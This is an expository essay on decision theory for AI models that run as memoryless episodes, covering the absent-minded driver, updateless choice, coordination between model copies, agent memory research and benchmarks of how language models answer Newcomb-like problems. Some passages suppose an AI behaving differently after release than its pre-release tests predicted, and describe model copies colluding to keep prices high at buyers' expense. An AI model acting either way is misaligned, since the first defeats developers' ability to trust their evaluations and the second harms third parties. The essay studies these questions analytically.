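Information can also make results worse. Suppose a control program runs one episode for each of three servers. Restarting the second server gains 3, and restarting the first or the third loses 2. A model that can't tell the servers apart expects to lose 1/3 from each restart, so it never restarts and gets 0. Now suppose each input includes a clue. At the first server the clue rules out the third, at the third server it rules out the first, and at the second server it rules out both others.

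If the model uses only these direct clues, at the first server it considers the first and second equally likely and expects to gain 1/2 from a restart. The same happens at the third server. It restarts all three and loses 1 in total, which is worse than a model without clues would do. The best plan is to restart only when the clue identifies the second server, which is worth 3, but the model's own calculation at the other two servers favors restarting.

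A language model could make the same mistake with a missing note. Suppose the control program adds "nothing has been done yet" to the input at stage one and adds nothing at stage two. The model can infer from the missing note that it is at stage two, but it may instead treat the absence as no information. An engineer can remove the need for this inference by naming the stage in both inputs.

*Information Flows and Memory in Games* (Battigalli and Generoso, 2021) proposes that the description of a game should separate its rules from the players' personal traits. This distinction is useful for software, where the control program determines what each input contains and the weights determine what the model infers from it. When a model can't tell two situations apart, the information set alone doesn't show whether the control program or the weights are responsible.

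Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, keep the standard theory by changing what the driver is uncertain about. Their driver may have a lapse at one exit, both or neither. During a lapse he drives past the exit, whatever he had planned, and forgets it. If he plans to leave, he gets home only when he has a lapse at the first exit and none at the second. If lapses are independent and each has probability e, planning to leave is worth 4e(1 − e) + e². This is V(e), so the lapses have the same effect as a random device. Planning to leave beats planning to continue when e is above 1/3.

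When this driver notices an exit, he learns that he isn't having lapses at both. If he were, either plan would have taken him to the motel, so ruling out that case doesn't change which plan he prefers, and he has no reason to depart on the road from the plan he chose at the bar. But this differs from the original problem, because a driver who plans to leave notices at most one exit per trip and so never has to make the same choice twice. In a second model, which keeps the original story and treats seeing an exit as information about the time, Milano and Perea find a probability of continuing of about 0.53. This is also the evidential thirder's answer, and its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 1.275.

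### What an agent has to remember

An agent can do well without remembering everything that distinguishes one situation from another. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that works in one of several environments without knowing which. They ask what its memory must contain for it to do nearly as well in each environment as an agent that knows. Their first theorem concerns a situation that looks the same in two environments but has no action that is good in both. An agent that does well in both environments must reach that situation with different memory contents in each.

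If the memory contents had the same distribution in both environments, the agent would have the same action probabilities in both. No action is right in both, so in at least one of them the agent would choose wrongly at least half the time. Its loss there would be at least half the loss from a wrong choice, multiplied by the probability of reaching the situation and by the weight on later payoffs. If the loss from a wrong choice is 1 and the other two factors are 0.9 each, the agent loses at least 0.405. An agent that loses no more than 0.1 in either environment must have memory contents that differ by at least 0.75, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

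The theorem doesn't require the memory to distinguish environments in which the same action is good. For example, a filter can block a message nobody wants without identifying the recipient. The theorem measures loss against an agent that knows its environment, which is a high standard. A blind driver who continues with probability 2/3 is following the best policy available to him, but he still scores 2.67 less than that agent.

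### Traces in the environment

The record of earlier work can also be in the world, outside the model and its notes. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, call an observation an *artifact* if it guarantees that the agent made some other particular observation earlier. In one of their examples, a reader folds the corner of a page when she stops. If she later sees the folded page, she knows that she has seen it unfolded. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be removed without losing information about what comes next. In the database example, a table that only stage one creates would work this way, because a model that found it would know without a log that stage one was over.

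Martin and colleagues also tested the idea on learners that had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Some learners saw the shortest path marked on the ground and others did not. A simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action that saw the path earned more reward than one with 64 that didn't. This result is weaker evidence about memory than it seems, because the designers drew the path to the goal, so it worked as a map as well as a record. The experiment in which the path forms as the learner moves is closer to the driver's case, and Martin and colleagues report that learners benefited there too.

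Their definition requires certainty, but real traces can go missing. Suppose the driver drops a marker whenever he continues, and finds it at the second intersection with probability s. He exits if he finds a marker. If he finds none, he should always continue as long as s is at least 1/3, and the plan is then worth 1 + 3s. The table compares this with the other two kinds of hint under the best policy for each, using figures calculated from the assumptions above.

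| Reliability of the hint | Sign at both intersections, right this often | First intersection recognised this often | Marker found at the second this often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| 0.8 | 2.72 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A missing marker sends the driver to the motel, which is worth 1, while failing to recognise the first intersection sends him into the disastrous area, which is worth 0. A wrong sign can lead to either outcome. An agent that can choose where to put its record therefore does better to put it where a failure does less damage.

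A trace can also be false. If someone has left a false marker at the first intersection with probability f, and real markers never go missing, the plan is worth 4(1 − f), which is better than the best blind policy until f reaches 2/3. A planner who knows f can take it into account. A model that treats every marker as proof is worse off, because it can be certain at the first intersection that it is at the second. Board's *The Deception of the Greeks* uses "deception" for cases where the action a player observes differs from the action someone actually took. The standard decision tree excludes such cases, because a player in it may be uncertain but never rules out what really happened.

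### How much a memory is worth

Piccione and Rubinstein assumed that the driver has no external memory aid, so they did not consider the trade-off between more memory and its cost. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers that trade-off and defines the value of a memory as the reduction in expected loss that it makes possible, compared with an empty memory. For the driver, signs with r = 0.8 are worth 2.72 − 1.33 = 1.39. A stage number that is always right is worth 2.67, so it is worth buying at any price below that.

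Lin and colleagues distinguish what a memory could contribute from what the model actually gains from it. In their example, an agent has to continue three linked projects. One is finished with probability 1/2, another has a valid audit receipt with probability 1/2, and the agent may release the third only if both conditions hold. The loss from a mistake is 1/4 on either of the first two projects and 1/2 on the release.

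| What the agent has | Lowest possible expected loss | Expected loss of an agent that falls back on a default plan when anything is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| A note on the finished project | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Both facts | 0 | 0 |

The note could reduce the loss by 1/8, but the agent with the default plan doesn't benefit from it. Old notes can even do harm. If a later notice invalidates the receipt and the agent still follows its stored plan, its expected loss is 1/4, compared with 1/8 for an agent that remembered nothing and assumed that nothing was finished or valid. A memory can be useful without containing any part of the answer, since a note on where to find the receipt can make it easier to look up.

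Lin and colleagues used 3,075 questions from three collections that test memory over long conversations, with two language models reading the memory. Stored notes and evidence looked up again from the original record each added something the other lacked. The ranking of the methods varied across tasks, and building a memory was easier to justify when the agent reused it. Most of the researchers work for MemTensor, a company that develops memory systems. The questions test whether a model can recall and use information, so they don't measure the gain from memory in tasks like the driver's, where several episodes share one payoff.

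### Which systems are still memoryless

Most designs for adding memory store text outside the model, so a call to the model without that text is still memoryless. Among the systems Lin and colleagues describe, MemGPT moves information between tiers of storage, Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and retrieves them later, and A-Mem maintains linked notes. Two more recent designs, Metis and MemT-1.0, keep a memory state inside the model's computation, so the model could behave differently in two episodes with the same input text.

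Even when a product has a memory, the model can still be unable to tell which episode of a task it is in, like the driver at an intersection. For example, if both stages of the database job receive a stored profile recording that the user prefers short answers, their inputs are longer but no easier to tell apart. To distinguish the stages, the memory has to contain something that changes between the episodes of one task, such as a record of which stage is complete.

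The value of a shared record also depends on timing. In the example with ten episodes of which exactly one should file a report, suppose all ten can read and write such a record. If they start together and read it before any has written to it, they learn nothing from it, and the best expected payoff is still 0.39. If they run in two groups of five, and the second group can see whether the first has filed, it rises to 0.58. If they run one at a time, the first episode files, the others see the report, and the payoff is always 1.

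Designers will keep some episodes memoryless on purpose, such as tests run in a simulation. The analysis of the blind driver applies to those episodes however good the product's memory is.

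## Which answer an episodic AI should follow

Someone has to choose whether a model without memory should be planning-optimal or action-optimal, but the choice often makes no difference. If the model can randomize and all its episodes serve one payoff, the planning-optimal policy is also action-optimal. For an absent-minded driver who cannot randomize, however, the best plan is not action-optimal. Some inferior policies are also action-optimal. The two standards also differ when each episode has its own payoff, or when others act on predictions of what the model will do.

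### The case for carrying out the plan

In his post on the paper by Aumann and colleagues, Wei Dai argues for *updateless choice*, in which the decision maker finds the policy that is best according to its prior probabilities and takes the action that policy gives for the present input. He writes the driver's problem as a short program that calls the driver's decision procedure once for each intersection, with a separate random string each time. The procedure averages the payoff over all possible pairs of strings, without using the probability of being at the first intersection, and finds that the average is highest when it answers "exit" for a third of the strings.

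Updateless choice still uses evidence. A policy gives an action for each input, so a driver who sees reliable signs continues at the one marked "first" and exits at the one marked "second". The signs determine which action he takes, but he still compares policies from the standpoint he had before seeing them.

This matters when an agent learns, before it acts, that it has already received the benefit. The usual example is Parfit's hitchhiker, which *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about Claude Opus 4.7, mentions as a case where decision theories disagree. A motorist finds a man stranded in the desert and will drive him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her there. Suppose the rescue is worth 1,000 to him and the payment costs him 100. Before the rescue, a policy of paying is worth 900 and a policy of not paying is worth 0. Once he is in town, paying costs him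 100 and gains him nothing. A causal reasoner refuses, as does an evidential reasoner who takes the rescue as a settled fact, but an updateless reasoner pays. A model is in a similar position if its developer releases it only after predicting from tests how it will behave once released.

The main argument for updateless choice is that it gets better results. The driver who follows the plan averages 4/3, and no driver averages more. In a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a forum post that compares these theories, Wei Dai uses a road with payoffs 1, 0 and 2. A causal thirder can get stuck at "always exit" there, as on the road with payoffs 2, 0 and 3, and he calls this reasoning "obviously crazy".

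A defender of the causal view can accept all these figures, because they compare policies and the defender's claim is about a single act. The man in town can agree that he is better off being someone who will pay, and still ask what he gains by paying now. This reply has force when a person's interests can differ between the desert and the town. It has less force for the driver, because the episode at an intersection has the same goal as the planner, so it gains nothing it values by departing from the plan and lowering the average.

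Wei Dai guesses that the economists may have passed over his solution because they were asking what is rational for human beings, who can find it too alien to accept or put into practice, and weren't thinking of an AI that can change its own decision theory. In the discussion under the post, he also admits that updateless choice gives the right actions but makes no use of the probability of being at the first intersection, which he finds unsatisfying as an account of belief. One commenter answers that the probability depends on the policy, so the driver has to choose the policy first and can calculate the probability afterwards. That order works well for a model. If a user asks which stage of a job is probably under way, the model can calculate an answer from its policy without having used that answer to choose the policy.

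### The case for choosing within the episode

Aumann and colleagues hold that an episode decides only its own action. A more general view from philosophy supports considering only the present standpoint. Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), and Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), argue that what a person should believe and do at a given moment depends only on their state of mind at that moment. Hedden holds that people should treat beliefs about their own attitudes at other times the same way as beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, a plan made yesterday doesn't bind anyone today, though it may be good evidence about what to do.

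This view is controversial as an account of people, who have memories and projects that last for years. But it describes memoryless episodes of a model fairly well, because one episode has no access to another's reasoning and has made no promise to it.

The time-slice view alone does not determine which probability the driver should use. But 2/3 is acceptable to both the causal thirder and the evidential double halfer, so he can follow the view and still act as the planner wished.

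The view leads to worse outcomes when the reasons an episode has at the time of choice don't favor the best plan. On the road with payoffs 2, 0 and 3, a causal reasoner who expects to exit at the other intersection should exit here. The planner can often solve this problem by adding the instruction "always continue" to every input. If the model expects its other episodes to obey, continuing is worth 3 at an intersection and exiting is worth 1 on average. The model doesn't have to treat the instruction as binding, as long as the instruction makes its expectation about the other episodes true. The hitchhiker case is harder to solve, because once the hitchhiker is in town, no expectation about anyone else makes paying worthwhile.

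The two camps therefore disagree mainly about what an episode chooses. Aumann and colleagues think it chooses one act. Cooper and colleagues mention several authors who think the agent chooses something more abstract, the output of its decision procedure, which affects both its own act and any accurate prediction of it. Piccione and Rubinstein raise a different objection, asking what could justify treating a rational decision maker as a set of independent agents.

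The action-optimal side is right that a language model's episodes are separate computations, but the planning-optimal side is right that they share one policy. An argument that changes the model's action probabilities in one episode changes them in every episode where the model would find the same argument. This is a reason to judge which arguments a model should accept by their effect on all the episodes, even if one thinks that each sampled action is a separate event.

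### Policies that are neither

Binmore and Lipman both argued for a policy other than the planning-optimal one. The approach that Piccione and Rubinstein attribute to Lipman leads to the time-consistent policy of continuing with probability 4/9. Lipman also denied that there is one true way to model how a person with imperfect recall sees his situation. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed, and concluded that decision theory and game theory "cannot give sharp answers" to such problems.

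That is a reasonable conclusion about a driver in a story that does not specify what he can control on the road. What a deployed model can control depends on its software, and the 4/9 policy fits only a model that can change its successors' behaviour and whose predecessors made no such change.

A narrower version of Lipman's point still holds. The software doesn't settle whether an episode should treat its own reasoning as evidence about other episodes, a question on which causal and evidential reasoners disagree.

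### When several plans are equally good

An episode that recomputes the plan must arrive at the same plan as the others. Suppose two episodes each choose a region, A or B, for half of a backup, and the backup works only if they choose the same region. If each picks A with probability p, the value is

V(p) = p² + (1 − p)².

Always picking A and always picking B are the two best plans, each worth 1. Episodes get that value if they break the tie the same way, but if each tosses its own coin, they get 1/2, the lowest value possible. Tossing a coin also passes the one-episode test, because when the other episode is equally likely to pick either region, neither choice is better.

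A fixed rule solves the problem if it gives the same result in every episode. Picking the region that comes first in the alphabet works. Picking the region listed first in the input fails if the control program shuffles the list, since the two episodes then agree only half the time. Models' tendency to favor one option makes them poor at randomizing, but it helps here. A model that has no rule but picks A 95% of the time will make the same choice in both episodes 90.5% of the time.

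Halpern and Pass show that ties can do more damage when the decision maker forgets something she saw. With perfect memory, ties do no harm, and she can recompute the best plan at every step and take any best action. Halpern and Pass change the match-nature game so that its two sides mirror each other. Stopping yields 2, going on and naming the side that chance picked yields 3, and naming the wrong side yields −6. One best plan is to stop after left, and to go on after right and name right. The other swaps left and right. Each has an expected payoff of 2.5, but a decision maker who has forgotten which plan she adopted can't tell which side to name.

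If she tosses a coin to choose between the two plans every time she has to act, she averages only 0.25. Half the time she stops and gets 2, and half the time she goes on and names a side at random, which is worth −1.5 on average. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent person might stop in both cases and get 2. In the main version of their theory, players commit to a policy at the start and know it later.

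Engineers can give a model the same advantage by putting the plan in every input. A sentence such as "if two plans are equally good, name right" is the same each time, so it doesn't reveal which episode is running or what the model saw in earlier ones. Stating the plan also helps when the best plan is hard to compute, since the model may make different mistakes if it has to work out the plan in each episode.

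Ties cause more trouble when the inputs differ. Suppose two episodes receive the numbers 1 and 2, and the task succeeds if they pick different regions. If each picks only the best action for its own number, A and B look equally good to both, and the alphabetical rule makes both pick A, so they fail. If each instead picks a complete policy, with one action for each number, two policies tie for best. The alphabetical rule then selects "A for 1, B for 2" in both episodes, and they succeed. *CDT=EDT=UDT* describes two versions of updateless choice, of which only the later one picks a complete policy.

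The post at first treated three approaches as equivalent: causal reasoning with thirding, evidential reasoning with halfing, and the earlier updateless version. Wei Dai objected that they differ in which episodes they can coordinate. The causal thirder can't coordinate even episodes with the same input. The evidential halfer can coordinate those, but not episodes with different inputs. The earlier updateless version can probably coordinate episodes with different inputs in some cases. The post's writer accepted the correction.

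### When each episode has its own payoff

Proposition 3 assumes that every episode serves the same payoff. Suppose instead that two companies use copies of one model to negotiate with each other, and each copy values only its own client's result. Both clients get 3 if both copies cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its client gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the shared policy is to cooperate with probability p, each client expects

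V(p) = 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

Each client's expected payoff is highest at p = 1, where it is 3. In a single episode, let q be the probability that the other copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever q is. The only policy that passes the causal test is to defect every time, which gives each client 1.

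The proof fails here because the planner's slope, V′(p) = 3 − 2p, is the sum of two effects, and a causal reasoner counts only the first. Raising the probability of cooperation in a client's own episode changes that client's payoff at a rate of −(1 + p), and raising it in the other episode changes it at a rate of 4 − p. The causal reasoner leaves out the second effect because it doesn't control the act in the other episode. When all episodes share a payoff, the reasoner in each episode counts the effect of its own act on the same total, so every effect is counted.

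The conflict between causal reasoning and policy choice disappears if each episode values the sum of the two results. Cooperating is then worth 5 + q and defecting 2 + 3q, so cooperating is better by at least 1. An evidential reasoner cooperates even if it values only its own client's result, provided it expects the other copy to act as it does. The conflict therefore depends on how the developer or operator has defined the payoff as well as on the decision theory.

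Cooperation between copies isn't always desirable. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which some prompts have two copies of a model run rival market stalls. Each copy either holds its price or slashes it, and both sellers do better if both hold than if both slash. Holding is the best policy for the sellers, but it makes buyers pay more. Two companies whose agents did this in a real market might also have a legal problem. A planner who counts the buyers' results may prefer a model that competes, and policy choice doesn't determine whose results should count.

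### Whose plan, and on what assumptions

"Best when judged beforehand" is incomplete without specifying who is judging, and when. A developer sets the weights for every deployment, while an *operator*, a company that builds a product on the model, writes instructions only for its own episodes. Both plan ahead, but they prefer different choices in the negotiation. The developer can choose one policy for both copies and prefers cooperation. An operator who can instruct only its own copy, and reasons causally, prefers that it defect.

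Cooper and colleagues note that a causal planner's answer to Newcomb's problem also depends on when the predictor gets its information. If it predicts from a person's DNA at birth, any later planning comes too late to affect the prediction, so causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes. Similarly, if a predictor forecasts a model's choice from a copy of its weights, a causal developer who plans before training ends wants the model to take one box, but a causal operator who writes instructions after the forecast wants it to take both. Cooper and colleagues avoid this difficulty by judging policies evidentially, so that choosing a policy is evidence about the prediction no matter when the choice is made.

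A plan can also rest on a false assumption about the number of episodes. In the example where exactly one of ten episodes should file a report, the best policy is to file with probability 1/10. If the operator later runs only one episode and the model keeps this policy, a report arrives only 10% of the time, when always filing would succeed every time. If the developer instead assumed one episode and the operator runs ten, all ten file and the payoff is 0.

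Suppose the planner is unsure how many episodes there will be, and gives probability π to ten and 1 − π to one. Always filing is worth 1 − π. Filing with a small probability is better only if π is above about 0.70, and the best small probability is then about 0.11. At π = 0.5, always filing is worth 0.50, while filing with the best small probability is worth only 0.25. A developer who sees mostly large deployments and an operator who sees mostly small ones can therefore both reason correctly and reach very different policies.

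Suppose the input sometimes includes the line "you are the only copy running". An updateless policy can specify a separate action for inputs with this line, so the model can use the information. The planner must still allow for the line being out of date or forged. If ten copies see the line whenever it is false, always filing is the best response to it as long as the line is true more than about 30% of the time. But if the planner never considered such a line, the plan doesn't cover it, and the model must judge during the episode what the planner would have wanted.

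The model could also choose from the standpoint of its own beliefs, which have the advantage of being available even in episodes that no developer or operator foresaw. But it is unclear which of its beliefs should count as the prior. *CDT=EDT=UDT* points out that updateless choice requires a fixed prior, while a reasoner with limited computing power revises its beliefs simply by thinking longer. If a model calculates for an hour and discovers that the usual plan is poor, following a prior fixed before the calculation would mean ignoring the discovery in some cases where that seems absurd. The post offers no solution, and its writer no longer endorses its direction, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

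Relying on its own prior also has a practical disadvantage for a model that serves other people. If the model is wrong about its situation, every copy with the same input will probably make the same mistake, and nobody outside the model has approved the plan. A developer's or operator's plan can also be wrong, but people can inspect it, test it and change it between episodes.

### What developers tell their models

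Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals with these questions. Because the model usually can't verify who is writing to it, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message in that context and asking which response would be the best policy overall. Under this approach, some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm. Others are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small. The constitution also says that copies with the same weights make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes add up.

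Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that later training aimed at an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in the constitution. It includes one evaluation of how well the model adheres to the constitution and another on decision theory.

Most requests resemble the earlier email filter case. Each answer has a separate effect, so the best policy over all senders is also the best response to an unknown sender, and thinking about policies mainly helps to get the probabilities right. Thinking about policies matters more when the same person can try again.

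Suppose 999 honest people send a request once each, and a correct answer is worth 1 to each of them. One malicious person sends the identical request up to 50 times and stops as soon as he gets an answer, with which he does damage D. If the model answers with probability c, the policy is worth

V(c) = 999c − D[1 − (1 − c)⁵⁰].

| Probability of answering | Value if D = 500 | Value if D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
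| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −412 | −1,796 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1,500 |
| 1 | 499 | −1,001 |

Always answering is the best policy when D = 500, and always refusing is best when D = 2,000. Refusing most of the time is a very bad policy in both cases, because it turns away most honest people but the malicious one still eventually gets his answer.

The causal one-episode test can't identify the right policy here, because both "always answer" and "always refuse" pass it at either level of damage. If the model always refuses, 50 of the 1,049 messages come from the malicious person, and a single exception would give him what he wants. With D = 500, answering just this once therefore loses about 23 on average, even though always answering is worth 499. If the model always answers, refusing just this once achieves nothing, because the malicious person asks again and gets his answer. This is true even with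 D = 2,000, where always answering loses 1,001. To tell these cases apart, the model has to compare whole policies and count repeated attempts as well as different people.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's guidance for its models, sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come before a developer's instructions, and a developer's come before a user's. Anthropic's constitution also gives different degrees of trust to Anthropic, operators and users. Rankings like these partly answer whose plan an episode should carry out. They help less when two copies work for different operators of equal rank, as in the negotiation, because each copy can follow its operator's instructions perfectly and both clients still end up with 1.

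### How language models answer

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to the summary in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, models that understood decision theory better or scored higher on general tests were more likely to take one box.

The current version is called DTBench. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and random guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about attitudes and have no agreed answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the first group right, so those questions have little use left as a test. A model that acts badly in such problems today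 probably already knows the theories.

*Opus 4.7 Part 1* reproduces Anthropic's test result that Claude models with a better understanding of decision theory also leaned more towards evidential decision theory on the attitude questions. When asked directly, however, Opus 4.7 says it does not endorse that theory. In the discussion, a member of the benchmark team says the questions rarely separate evidential decision theory from *functional decision theory* (FDT), a relative of updateless choice in which the agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. The rise in "evidential" answers could therefore equally be a rise in updateless ones.

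Opus 4.7 did not fully support the evidential answer on 17 of the questions that the team member examined. On 13 of these, evidential and updateless reasoners agree, so the model was leaning towards the causal answer. Only two of the 17 depended on whether to update on one's observations, as in the hitchhiker's case. The team was tentatively planning to measure updating separately, which would require more questions where it changes the answer. That measure would be more useful for memoryless episodes.

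Models answer less ambiguously when asked to name a theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. This is weak evidence about what a model would do in a task, because naming a theory is easy for a model that has read a lot about it.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an early 2026 test of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. A short prompt asked for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem and to Sleeping Beauty, which involves memory loss. All seven took one box and gave heads a probability of 1/3. The write-up describes the test as exploratory and notes that the wording may have influenced the result.

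A model that used both answers together in an evidential calculation would be an evidential thirder, so it would continue with probability 0.53 on the driver's road and accept bets that lose money. But an updateless model could also answer 1/3 when asked for its belief and still choose its policy by V(p). A test that covers belief and action in separate problems would not distinguish the two models, but a tester could do so by offering a bet at each awakening or asking for the driver's probability of continuing.

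The same post reduced the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001, and DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. A planner who assumed the predictor was right 99% of the time would also switch, because taking one box yields $990.99 on average and taking both yields $1,010.01. One box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support the post's suggestion that a model which switches wasn't reasoning from principle. DeepSeek made this expected-value calculation. Grok reached roughly the same two figures and still chose one box, which is hard to justify under any of the theories without assuming a near-perfect predictor.

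How far a model should treat its choice as evidence about another system depends on how alike they are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures this likeness as the share of Newcomb-like questions on which two agents give the same answer. Two agents that answered at random would agree 34.1% of the time. In one sample question, which bears on updateless choice, Alice is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and she is deciding whether to buy a sleep mask. The mask can be worth buying only if seeing the money would lead her to act differently than she would have planned.

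A model's answers to such questions can also change during training. The Kimi experiment trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts in which it played against a copy of itself. A run that cooperated lost one point and gave the copy two. For each prompt, the trainers sampled 16 runs and graded each by its average result against the other 15. They then reinforced each run by the difference between its grade and the group's average.

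Suppose 8 of the 16 runs cooperate. Each cooperating run gets −0.07 on average and each defecting run gets 1.07, so training makes defection more likely. The group's average is 0.5, and it would be 1 if every run cooperated, but the method subtracts the average, which removes the information that the shared policy could do better. This training rule amounts to the causal test. If the trainers had graded each run by the total for both players, a cooperating run would have scored 1.47 and a defecting run 0.53, and training would have made cooperation more likely.

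After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory, across 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. The experimenters chose the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a production model on games that directly mirror this set-up. They expect the pressure in ordinary multi-agent training to be weaker and noisier, though there may be far more of it. They have no good estimate of the overall effect.
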